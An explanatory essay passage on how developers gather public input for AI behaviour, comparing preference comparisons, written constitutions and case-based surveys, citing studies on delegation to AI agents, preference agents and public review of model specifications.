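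Comparisons can favor a reply that most people slightly prefer and a few strongly dislike. Suppose three people give a blunt reply 90, 85 and 5, and all give a mild reply 80. The blunt reply wins two comparisons out of three, but its average is 60 against 80. A machine trained only on which reply won would learn to be blunt. Asking for scores preserves the third person's strong dislike, but people use the numbers differently. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons partly because people gave them more consistently.

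### Cases and principles

A developer can ask people which principles a machine should follow instead of asking about particular cases. A written constitution like Claude's sets out such principles. It can cover situations that nobody thought to ask about, and outsiders can read it and object. They can't do this with a reward model fitted to thousands of comparisons, because it has no written principles to read.

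In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The organisers built a constitution from the principles that won support across groups with different opinions. About half of it overlapped with Anthropic's constitution at the time, and it emphasised impartiality and accessibility more. A model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's, and people rated the two models about equally helpful and harmless.

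So the public can write principles that a developer can use. But statements that win broad support tend to leave out what people disagree about most, which is often where a developer needs guidance. Broad wording can also hide disagreement. Nearly everyone could accept "The car should be considerate," even if one passenger thinks it means stopping at the bus stop and another thinks it means not holding up the traffic behind. In the British workshops on automated vehicles, many people accepted "careful and competent" as a standard only after learning what it meant.

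Asking about specific cases reveals such differences. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. The survey covered 45 tasks that an AI agent might do, in nine areas of life. Each person considered one task from each area and rated how much of it they would want the AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all). The average was 2.40 for travel and 2.37 for communication, but only 1.51 for mental health and emotional support.

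People also described how they wanted the AI to do the task. In about 77% of the descriptions for scheduling appointments, they wanted it to carry out the task itself. In 92% of those for support during emotional distress, they wanted it to help or to work alongside them. A single principle for how independently an AI should act would fit one of these tasks badly.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work while a person keeps control of important decisions. Some people requested this directly, such as one who wanted the AI to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". But only 8.8% of the descriptions included an explicit request for review, approval or the power to override the AI. The people who wrote the others may have taken that control for granted or not wanted it. Two researchers could interpret the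 same answers differently and derive different principles from them.

Another weakness of the survey, common to most questions about cases, is that participants imagined the agents instead of using them. Wheeler and colleagues expect that real errors and benefits could change participants' answers. Most participants also knew AI well. Because the survey didn't record how participants do these tasks themselves, it shows what they would hand over but not whether they want the AI to do it differently.

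Approving a general description of one's wishes may not mean much either. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026), 12 people in Britain helped write descriptions of themselves for AI agents that would make home energy choices. They corrected the drafts, tested the agents, and mostly came to feel the agents represented them well. Some thought the agent expressed their preferences better than they could. But when the people and their agents separately answered questions about five new situations, their agreement was mixed. The agents' answers were also more decisive than the people's and more alike.

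Fell warns that taking part can itself lead people to trust too much. The study was small, and many people have no settled views about home energy, so some of the disagreement may have come from people changing their minds. Still, the result is a reason to check a constitution against cases even when the public has helped write it, because people who recognise their own words in a principle may assume that a machine will apply it as they would.

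In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge possible replies from a chatbot, then compared their judgements with its Model Spec. The two largely agreed, and the company changed parts of the document where they didn't.

Mina and her neighbours could do the same for their town. They might start with the rule that cars should stop for anyone who may want to cross. After a month of cars stopping for everyone at the bus stop, they could narrow it to people who face the road or move towards it. Then someone would point out that a blind pedestrian may not face the road before crossing, and the group would have to decide whether to change the rule again or accept more unnecessary stops.
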